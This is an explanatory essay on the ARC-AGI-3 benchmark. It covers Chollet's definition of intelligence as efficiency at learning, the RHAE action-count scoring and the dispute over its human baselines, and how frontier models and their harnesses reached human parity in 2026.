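# Action Efficiency as a Measure of Intelligence: The Thesis Behind ARC-AGI-3

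## Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning

ARC-AGI-3 tests artificial intelligence with small, unfamiliar computer games that come without instructions. A machine's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The test is based on the thesis that intelligence is efficiency at learning and that counting actions can measure it. On this view, a machine will have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) when it learns new things as efficiently as a human does.

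The idea goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google. In it, he proposed a definition of intelligence, a formula for it, and a first test, a collection of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI). The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now designs the tests and runs yearly competitions on them. In *ARC-AGI Series*, an overview of the tests, the foundation contrasts its definition of AGI with a popular one, a system that can automate most economically valuable work. It calls the popular definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, for reasons that come from Chollet's argument about skill.

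### Why skill is not enough

In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a machine would need planning, perception and several kinds of learning to play championship chess, because human players need them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with tree search and hand-written chess knowledge. Its builders had learned how to make a chess program, but neither that knowledge nor the program itself was much use beyond similar board games.

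We can fairly infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with abilities that would serve for many other things. The inference fails for a machine that reached the same skill by another route. In Chollet's phrase, developers can "buy" skill with prior knowledge or with data. They can write the solution in themselves, in which case the intelligence on display is theirs, or they can supply training data until the system has seen something close to every situation it will meet. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores past situations with a suitable response to each, and answers a new situation with the response to the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, though it has almost no ability to deal with anything new.

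Chollet's recent example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet objects to treating such results as progress towards general intelligence. He accepts measuring a skill when that skill is the goal, as when someone who needs a chess program tests how well it plays chess.

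### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Learners can use different amounts of resources to acquire the same skill, so a measure of intelligence has to account for what they used. His definition depends on four other terms.

*Scope* is the range of tasks used to compare learners, with each task weighted by how much the evaluator values it. *Priors* are what the system knows about a task before encountering it. Only relevant knowledge counts, so unrelated facts add almost nothing to a learner's priors. *Experience* is the relevant, new information that the system receives while learning. If a fast learner understands a hundred-step lesson after ten steps, the other ninety add nothing to its experience, while all hundred count for a slow learner who needs them.

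*Generalization difficulty* is how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that was good enough in training. Suppose a system has to label points on a line and has seen two of them, –0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on a test point at –0.1 whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. A task with many such surprises has high generalization difficulty. If the simplest training solution still works in the test, the difficulty is zero and success adds nothing to the measure of intelligence.

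Schematically, each task in the scope contributes

**expected value of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)**

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions, weighted by the value of each task. The expectation runs over the different courses of training the system might go through. Only those that bring it to the required skill count, so a learner that gets there half the time receives about half the credit.

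Suppose two learners both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1. Learner A faces a difficulty of 0.8, starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 2.0. Learner B has the same difficulty and priors but needs experience of 0.7, so it scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 1.0. A test of skill would rank them equal, but on Chollet's measure A is twice as intelligent, at least at this task.

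Learner C starts with priors of 0.7, because its developers built in most of the solution, and needs the same experience as A. The bottom of the fraction rises to 1.0, which alone would cut C's score to 0.8. But the difficulty also falls, because Chollet measures it relative to what the system contains at the start. If 70% of the solution is already there, at most about 30% remains to be found. C's difficulty and score are therefore both at most about 0.3, and its score is less than a sixth of A's for the same skill.

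The fraction does not include computing time. A learner that spends a week on each example scores the same as one that answers at once, provided both need the same information. Chollet mentions that one could add efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk, but he leaves them out because he thought information was the most useful thing to measure at that stage.

The numbers in the example are invented, and they have to be. Chollet defines his quantities through *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have low complexity, since a one-line program prints them; a million random digits have no description much shorter than themselves. Write H(S) for the complexity of the shortest program S that solves the task, and H(S | X) for the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has X to work from. Then

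- priors = 1 − H(S | initial system) / H(S)
- generalization difficulty = H(S | training solution, initial system) / H(S)

with experience defined in the same way, as the drop in H that each new piece of data makes possible, added up over the training and divided by H(S).

No algorithm can compute H for every input. In *On a measure of intelligence*, which discusses Chollet's paper, the logician Gurevich (2024) adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H. Finding shorter programs lowers an estimate of H, but there is no way to know how much lower it could go. The ratios also depend on the programming language. Gurevich imagines a language in which the numerator of the difficulty fraction is 1 and the denominator is 100, which gives 0.01. In a second language where every program is a million units longer, the same fraction is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or nearly 1,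 so one of the easiest tasks becomes one of the hardest. One could settle on a single language, as Gurevich grants, but H would still be uncomputable.

Chollet wrote only of optimizing a "computable approximation" of the formula. Gurevich thinks the mathematics can serve as inspiration and that the approach doesn't really depend on it, which seems right. But this means any practical test has to replace priors, experience and difficulty with things that can be counted, and its designers have to justify those choices without relying on the formula.

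Chollet wrote that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that he did not offer his as the "one true" definition. He wanted something that researchers could act on. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich asked for his opinion, wondered what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. Gurevich doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but he finds it hard to deny that it is one manifestation of intelligence.

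### Humans as the yardstick

An average over tasks depends on which tasks go into it, and no neutral choice exists. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, all optimization methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a good learner is always good at a particular range of problems. Chollet argues that this applies to people too. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but could not survive on Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when looking for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple algorithm.

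He concludes from this that general intelligence can only mean generality across the tasks that matter to humans, the only scope we can currently assess. He therefore rejects attempts to rate all minds on a single absolute scale, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence". A fair comparison gives a person and a machine the same tasks and the same skill level to reach. If they also start with similar priors, the one that needs less experience to reach that level is more intelligent.

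It is hard to ensure that people and machines start with similar priors, because nobody can list everything either one knows. Chollet therefore restricts the tasks to *core knowledge*, the small set of assumptions that humans seem to have from birth or acquire very early. Following the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others, he lists four kinds: the existence of solid, lasting objects; the fact that some of these objects are agents with goals; small numbers and simple arithmetic; and elementary geometry, such as inside and outside. The tasks can't use words, arrows or pictures of cats, because people have to learn those. He admitted that psychologists had not settled the exact list.

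Chollet wrote that testers should not use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. That condition now looks hard to meet, because today's language models have read a large part of the public internet. How much this reading counts against them depends on how relevant it is to the task. To limit that relevance, ARC's designers relied on tasks that nobody could have prepared for.

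### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

A task in the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Each task has its own rule, and the organizers keep the tasks used for official scoring secret.

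For years the puzzles remained hard for AI systems. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks. By early 2024 the record was still only about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000. Progress came from systems that adapt while taking the test, either by training further on the examples given or by using long chains of reasoning. The winning entry of 2024 reached 53.5%. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task.

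By then the test had a known flaw. Chollet and colleagues found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one entry from 2020, mostly by brute-force search through combinations of ready-made operations. Nearly half the test could therefore be solved with computing power and very little abstraction. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules interact, or apply in steps that each depend on the last. Each task was solved by at least two members of the public. A version of o3 that scored 53% on the first test scored 3% on the second.

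This benchmark lasted less than two years. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of the tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four teams passed 85% on the private tasks and the winner reached 91.25%. These systems were neither giant nor run on a laboratory's budget. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an openly available model, no internet access and twelve hours on four modest graphics processors.

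By then, the ARC Prize Foundation had lost confidence in static puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer can prepare for a secret test without seeing it. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this over millions of puzzles covers so many of the likely tasks that few of the secret ones are unfamiliar. In Chollet's formula, this raises priors and lowers generalization difficulty, so measured intelligence should fall. The ARC score rises instead, because it is only the share of tasks solved. That share can stand for efficiency as long as solvers are about equally unprepared, which is no longer true when some have trained this way.

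It is uncertain how much of the progress came from training on generated puzzles. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which matches the ARC colour code. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, but much weaker evidence that it included millions of generated puzzles, since the public tasks have been online since 2019. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, concede that they cannot say how large the effect is, or whether developers intended it. They also describe the winning entry of 2025, which made heavy use of synthetic puzzles, so the method plainly helps. However, a tiny network with no prior training, fitted afresh to each puzzle, solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1, though only 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

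New puzzles less like the published ones would have dealt with part of the problem. But static puzzles have another limitation, which Chollet pointed out in 2019. Every solver gets the same few examples, and the answer is marked right or wrong, so the result cannot show how much information the solver needed. Chollet suggested letting test-takers ask for new examples and receive feedback until they could solve the task reliably, and scoring them by the amount of feedback they used. He wrote that this would be "a more direct measure of intelligence".

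## The case for counting actions, and how the score works

*ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), ARC Prize's report on the first three games, states the thesis as "Intelligence is efficiency." An unfamiliar game comes close to the test that Chollet suggested in 2019. Every move returns new information, players choose what to find out, and anyone can count the moves.

### Why actions

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's 2026 paper, the games require four abilities. Players have to explore, because a game reveals little until they act. They have to build a model of how the game works to predict what a move will do. They have to work out the goal, because nobody tells them what it is. Finally, they have to plan how to reach it, and change the plan when something unexpected happens. The earlier puzzles mainly tested modelling.

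ARC Prize divides a player's actions into exploration, which uncovers the rules, and execution, which carries out a strategy. A player who understands the game quickly needs fewer actions to explore, and one who plans well needs fewer to execute. Someone who presses buttons at random may eventually win, but only after many actions. The total number of actions therefore measures how efficiently a player turns information from the game into a working strategy. The count has to come from the player's first run, because a second would partly measure memory.

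In the foundation's 2025 preview competition, an entry called Blind Squirrel completed 13 levels in 109,108 actions and scored 6.71%. Another, Fluxonian, completed only five levels, but it used 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%. A test that counted only completed levels would have ranked Blind Squirrel higher.

Players also use data, time and computing power, and they risk their safety if a wrong move can cost them a life. Chollet's 2019 formula covered only information, but the 2026 paper represents all of these with the action count, which the foundation calls an "opinionated decision". The foundation argues that the count exposes brute force, since trying everything takes many moves. Fewer moves also mean fewer observations and less exposure to danger, so the count reflects data and risk. A move is the same thing for a person and a machine, so the two can be compared directly.

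This argument works well for data and risk, but not for time and computing power, because a player can think as long as it likes between moves without raising the count. The foundation still treats the count as a measure of learning. Chollet and colleagues write of "action efficiency (i.e., learning efficiency)" and expected ARC-AGI-3 to provide the first formal comparison of people and AI on this measure.

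One precursor of the idea comes from robot navigation. A robot that wanders through a building until it happens to find the kitchen has reached its goal, but it hasn't navigated well. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended a measure called Success weighted by Path Length (SPL). A failed trip scores zero, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. A robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary gets 0.5, as does one that takes the shortest path half the time and otherwise fails. Anderson and colleagues called the measure stringent and expected 0.5 to be a good result in a reasonably complex building that the robot had never seen. They also suggested testing people to calibrate the measure. ARC-AGI-3 uses human performance in place of the shortest path.

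ARC Prize also drew on *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, a paper from the lab of the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. It adopted the paper's method of counting the actions a player needs for each level and plotting the running total, which puts people and machines on one chart.

### The games

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player can press five keys, undo a move or click on any cell, though not every game offers all of these controls. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. In the game ls20, the player moves around a map and has to transform a symbol until it matches another object.

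Each game has at least six levels, and the 25 public games have 183 between them, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that plays them. The first level is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Players can restart a level at any time, but the restart counts as an action and never returns them to a level they have completed, according to Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

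The designers tried to rule out luck and prior knowledge. Random play should generally solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they accept more luck in the tutorials. For example, random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts. Like the earlier puzzles, the games assume only core knowledge, so they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". They also have to differ from existing video games and from each other. By the designers' test, two games probably have too much in common if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is a rough, practical counterpart to the program lengths in Chollet's formula.

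The benchmark has 135 games. The 25 public games demonstrate the format and are deliberately easier than the private ones. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the other 55, which are fully private, for its competition. Many of the private games' mechanics do not appear in the public set, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles. To beat the benchmark, an AI has to match human action efficiency on average across private games it has not seen before.

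### Calculating the score

The official score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each level that the AI completes:

**level score = (human baseline / AI actions)²**

The human baseline is the number of actions a middle-ranked player needed, among those who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. An AI scores 100% if it matches the baseline, 25% if it takes twice as many actions, 1% if it takes ten times as many, and zero if it fails to complete the level. The foundation squares the ratio of human to AI actions because it thinks half credit is too generous for an AI that needs twice as many actions as a person.

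The foundation compares level by level because some levels are much longer than others. In the game vc33, people need fewer than five actions for level 1 and about 50 for level 6, so the long levels would dominate a total for the whole game. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, with a weight of 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2, and so on. Early levels count for less because a player can get through them with little exploration or even by chance. The final result is the plain average of all game scores.

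Suppose a game has five levels (fewer than a real one) and an AI fails to complete the last:

| Level | Human baseline | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 5.14 |

The game score is 5.14 / 15, or about 34%. If only completion mattered, the AI would get 10 / 15, or 67%. With the plain ratio instead of its square, it would get 44%.

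Very different performances can lead to the same score. An AI that plays the first three of these levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 40%. An AI that completes all five but needs 58% more actions than people on each also scores 40%.

An AI can also beat the baseline. If it found a two-action shortcut through a level that takes people 20 actions, the ratio would be ten, and without a limit this one level would outweigh the rest of the game. The foundation therefore set a limit of 1.15, but its documents differ on how to apply it. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit to the ratio before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 1.3225. But the paper's text and the scoring documentation both give 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), two papers on AI agents that play the games, both describe the official scoring program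 as taking the squared ratio or 1.15, whichever is smaller. The equation is therefore almost certainly a mistake. An AI reaches the limit when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

Each game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 67% in the example, however fast the AI was on the first four. *Witness* (2026), which introduces a set of puzzle games and borrows this scoring method, explains that speed on one level can make up for slowness on another, but never for an unsolved level. If the AI in the example had scored 1.15 on each of the first four levels, it could have taken 59 actions on the last, instead of 50, and still scored 100%.

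The score shares a weakness with SPL, the robotics measure it is modeled on. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), a set of recommendations for testing robots that search for objects, points out that SPL leaves very little room for error on short routes but allows large detours on long ones. In the same way, two wasted actions lower the ARC score to 51% on a level with a baseline of five, but only to 92% on a level with a baseline of 50. The weights reduce this effect to the extent that short levels come early.

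### What "humans solve 100%" means

The baselines come from a study the foundation ran at a testing centre in San Francisco, where 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which accompanies the published data, reports 458 participants.) Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. Each person had one attempt per game, with no instructions and a 30-minute limit. The foundation excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games with little effort.

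About ten people tried each game, and the foundation only considered games that at least two of them had completed from the first level to the last. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve all or even most of them. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35. The foundation's figures for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Many of the people who didn't finish probably gave up, since half of all unsuccessful attempts in the study lasted less than six minutes.

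At the launch in March 2026, the foundation compared this 100% with AI scores below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that the two figures used different scales. The human figure was the share of games that at least two people had completed, while the AI figure was an efficiency score with a squared penalty for every extra move.

### The dispute over the baseline

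The launch version of the score was stricter than the present one. The baseline was the second-best result among the ten or so people who had tried the game, and no level score could exceed 1. In a Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3*, a user passed on objections from a critic who posts as scaling01. The critic argued that an AI as good as an ordinary person would score far below 100%, because the foundation compared its action count with that of nearly the best player and squared the ratio. If the median person solved 60% of the puzzles and needed 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player (both figures are guesses), that person would score 0.6 × (1 / 1.5)², or about 27%.

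Chollet replied in the same discussion that many AI benchmarks compare machines with people who hold PhDs, whereas his testers were regular people, a large fraction of them unemployed or underemployed. He considered the second-best result very achievable because even the best testers had been far from optimal. He also called the formula "pretty standard" because it came from SPL. The ratio does come from SPL, but SPL does not square it. He did not say what an average person would score, which was the critic's main point.

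On 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the limit on a level's score from 1 to 1.15. ARC Prize gave two reasons. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach however well the person played afterwards, so a baseline near the top partly measured luck. Some testers had also beaten the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one, yet scored below 100% because the limit kept their fast levels from making up for the slow one.

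The foundation put the effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. This is plausible for the AI systems, whose scores were close to zero, but it seems low for people. *Workspace Optimization* reports that the baselines of the 15 games republished that day rose by 11.3% in total. Part of the increase came from changes to the games, so it is only a rough guide. But because of the squaring, an increase of that size would raise a score of 0.5% to about 0.6%, and a score of 50% to about 62%.

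The scoring formula still includes the squaring. *momom2's shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, objects that squaring makes the score informative mainly near human level. For example, an AI that improves from ten times the human action count to five times gains three points on a level, while one that improves from twice the human count to parity gains 75. The score therefore suits a test of whether machines have caught up with people, but it is a poor measure of progress before that point.

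momom2 also estimated, from the charts in the foundation's paper, that an average person would score somewhere between 40% and 80%. The range is wide and the method rough, but an average below 100% is what one would expect, partly because the median covers only people who completed the level. On r11l, which everyone completed, the baseline is the sixth-best result out of ten. Only two of 14 people completed the last level of bp35, and when two people finish, the foundation's rule picks the slower one. The "median" there is the second-best result out of 14.

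When only two or three people complete a level, the new and old rules use the same player for the baseline. This happens on the last level of five of the 25 public games, and the last level carries the most weight. To match the baseline on every level, an AI therefore has to equal a middling player on the levels that nearly everyone completes, and one of the best two or three players on the hardest levels.

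## Whether an action count measures efficiency at learning

In a little over a year, the best scores on ARC Prize's games rose from the level of near-random search to human parity. Researchers can now examine whether these high scores come from efficient learning or from something the action count leaves out.

### From random search to parity

StochasticGoose won the 2025 preview contest with a score of 12.58%. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture and favoured those, but otherwise chose largely at random. It needed 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels. ARC Prize classed the approach as "Smart Random" and conceded that random search worked too well on some of the preview games.

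The full benchmark of March 2026 made random search much less likely to succeed, and language models could barely play it. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 then quadrupled that record. GPT-6 Astra reached parity in September.

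The later scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
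|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores up to July come from the official harness of the time, which resembled the Standard harness. The scores since October come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal.

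Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 contest with a score of 72.56%. ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December. Contestants' systems have to play the private games offline, so they can't use commercial models over the internet, and they have one graphics processor and nine hours for the whole set. Banwait (2026) reports in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that the leading entry in June, also from Tufa Labs, scored 1.21%.

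### The gap that ARC Prize expected

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. (That run scored 98.6%; the 99.9% score came from a lower reasoning setting.) Each level's score is capped, so the scores reflect little of this lead.

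Before the launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to continue to separate people from machines, and thought an AI able to solve a game might still need far more exploration than a person. It now says this holds only for brute force. Frontier models either fail to work out a game or, once they understand it, play within the human range.

Part of this all-or-nothing pattern comes from the rules of the test. To limit costs, the foundation stops an AI on any level once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline, so no completed level can exceed that ratio. But Banwait found a similar pattern with a much looser limit. His agent, which runs on an open model, could take about 2,000 actions in each public game. It completed 143 of the 183 levels, and its median action count on those was 0.77 times the baseline. It finished 40.6 points short of a perfect score, losing 29.3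 points on levels it never completed and 11.3 for extra actions on levels it did complete.

For current models, the action count adds less to a count of completed levels than ARC Prize expected. It is still useful for exposing a system like StochasticGoose. But when two models both understand a game, their scores are weak evidence of which one learned it faster.

### Computation in place of actions

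*ARC-AGI-3* does not count thinking between moves, tool calls, or retries inside the model as actions. A machine can therefore use fewer actions by computing more, so a low count might reflect a lot of thinking rather than quick learning.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al.) describes a harness in which a model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes a program that predicts the effect of each action, tests it against the moves made so far, and corrects it where the predictions fail. Finally, it uses the program to search for a winning sequence of moves, which adds nothing to the action count.

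With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in official testing. A combination of Claude models scored 98.98%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, then kept the better result. Still, the gain is far too large for reruns alone to explain.

Other successful agents work in similar ways. Frieder's contest agent, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, tests hypotheses about a game with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files so it doesn't have to rediscover them. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, the model built its own tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and wrote a script to check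 its predictions against what happened. Even without code, it described games in its notes using a compact algebraic notation of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms.

This computation can't replace observation, because a simulated game is useless if its rules are wrong, and an agent can only find the rules by making real moves. Thinking hard about each move may extract more information from it, but that is a large part of what efficient learning means. The objection is stronger for moves made after the rules are learned. Suppose a level takes at least 20 actions for a player who knows the rules. A person explores for 10 actions and then takes 30 more because of detours, for a total of 40. A machine also explores for 10 but then plans a perfect route, for a total of 30. It has used 25% fewer actions without learning the rules any faster.

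ARC Prize's figures for Astra combine exploration with execution, so they don't show how much of its lead comes from each. The foundation counts planning as part of intelligence, but "learning efficiency" is too narrow a name for a score that also measures planning.

The computation for Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize puts the cost of its human testers at $12.78 per attempt before bonuses, but people fail more often. If they complete 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each completed game costs about $35 with the bonus, or a tenth of Astra's price. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. Comparing that figure with Astra's price is unfair, because the price of a commercial model also covers chips, staff and profit.

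The foundation responds by reporting cost separately. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost against performance, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. Cost covers the computing a system used, and the action count covers the experience it needed. This is a good answer under Chollet's 2019 definition, which leaves computing out, but it is inconsistent with the foundation's later decision to use a single action count to represent computing power as well.

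The amount of computation needed also seems to be falling. Nine hours for the contest's 55 private games is about ten minutes per game, while the median successful human attempt took 8.1 minutes. Astra's cost fell from $23,457 with reasoning effort set to "none" to $17,332 at "max", so more reasoning per move doesn't have to mean more computation in total.

### Knowledge that players bring with them

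Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, but an action count measures only experience. Two players with the same count may have started with very different knowledge. Language models, for example, are trained on much of what people have written about games, puzzles and programming.

ARC Prize tries to make such knowledge useless instead of measuring it. The games differ from existing ones, and those used for official scores are secret. The foundation also gives no credit for preparation, because a model should be in the same position as a person visiting the testing centre for the first time. It keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. It also tries to discount systems built or trained for games of this kind, because their scores partly reflect their designers'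 intelligence.

These measures work well against memorized solutions but less well against training on similar games. The foundation can inspect a harness but not a commercial model's training data, and a developer could generate thousands of lookalike games, as developers could with the earlier puzzles. The foundation promises to discount such preparation only "to the extent possible".

There is some evidence that the games were new to many models. In ARC Prize's results for the autumn of 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% and 2.6%. What helped these models with the puzzles did not help them much in the games. Larger laboratories could still have prepared for the games. Contest entrants did prepare. One of Frieder's submissions uses a model with extra reinforcement learning, though not on the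 test games. Contest scores are therefore evidence of what a purpose-built system can do, not of how well a general model learns.

General knowledge is harder to exclude, because a new game keeps players from knowing the solution in advance but not from knowing good methods for finding it. Astra's programs for tu93 used standard techniques for finding routes and planning ahead, which few members of the public could write down. In Chollet's terms, these are relevant priors. People also have priors, from handling real objects and, in many cases, from years of video games. Nobody has measured the priors of Astra or of people, so Astra's result shows only that it needs less new experience than people do, on top of what each already knows. Astra probably started with more relevant knowledge. If so, it would do less well on Chollet's formula than the action counts suggest, though nobody can calculate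 by how much.

### Memory and the harness

In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and completed *Pokémon FireRed*, yet scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's small puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

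The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames. Level 6 of vc33 takes a person about 50 actions, so a model could lose the level's first frames before finishing it.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, accepted general-purpose settings that are available to all customers and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, but still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He thought the settings might make comparisons between companies less equal, but found this acceptable if testers report the settings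 and the cost.

The Provider Adapter harness applies this principle, and with Astra the difference was even larger. This could mean that the adapter supplies an ability the model lacks. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, where the model must decide for itself what to write down. This is a real skill, and models differ in it. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points under the Standard harness, but Astra scores higher with the adapter.

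The other reading is that the Standard harness deprives models of memory that people have. A tester in San Francisco, who had no notepad, remembered the game and her own reasoning from one move to the next. A model under the Standard harness has a notepad but lacks this memory. The adapter contains nothing about the games, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products. On games that Astra solved under both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter.

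With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. At that setting there should be little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, so most of the 61-point difference probably comes from keeping a better record of the game. Astra could still reason in its visible replies.

The adapter makes for a fairer comparison with people, because every human player can remember what happened a minute ago. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Sol scored below that even with both settings on, so memory was not its only problem. Two months later, Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness, on games that are also harder for people. It had probably passed the average tester without the adapter, though it was still well short of the baseline.

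### Reading grids of numbers

People see an ARC-AGI-3 game as a coloured picture, while in official testing the models receive each frame as text. Banwait argues that the scores depend more on this difference in perception than on any weakness in planning. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. Given a grid of numbers, it bumped into walls for 200 to 300 actions and never finished. With an ordinary picture, it needed between 12 and 24 actions. When it could also write code, it needed six, fewer than the human baseline of about ten.

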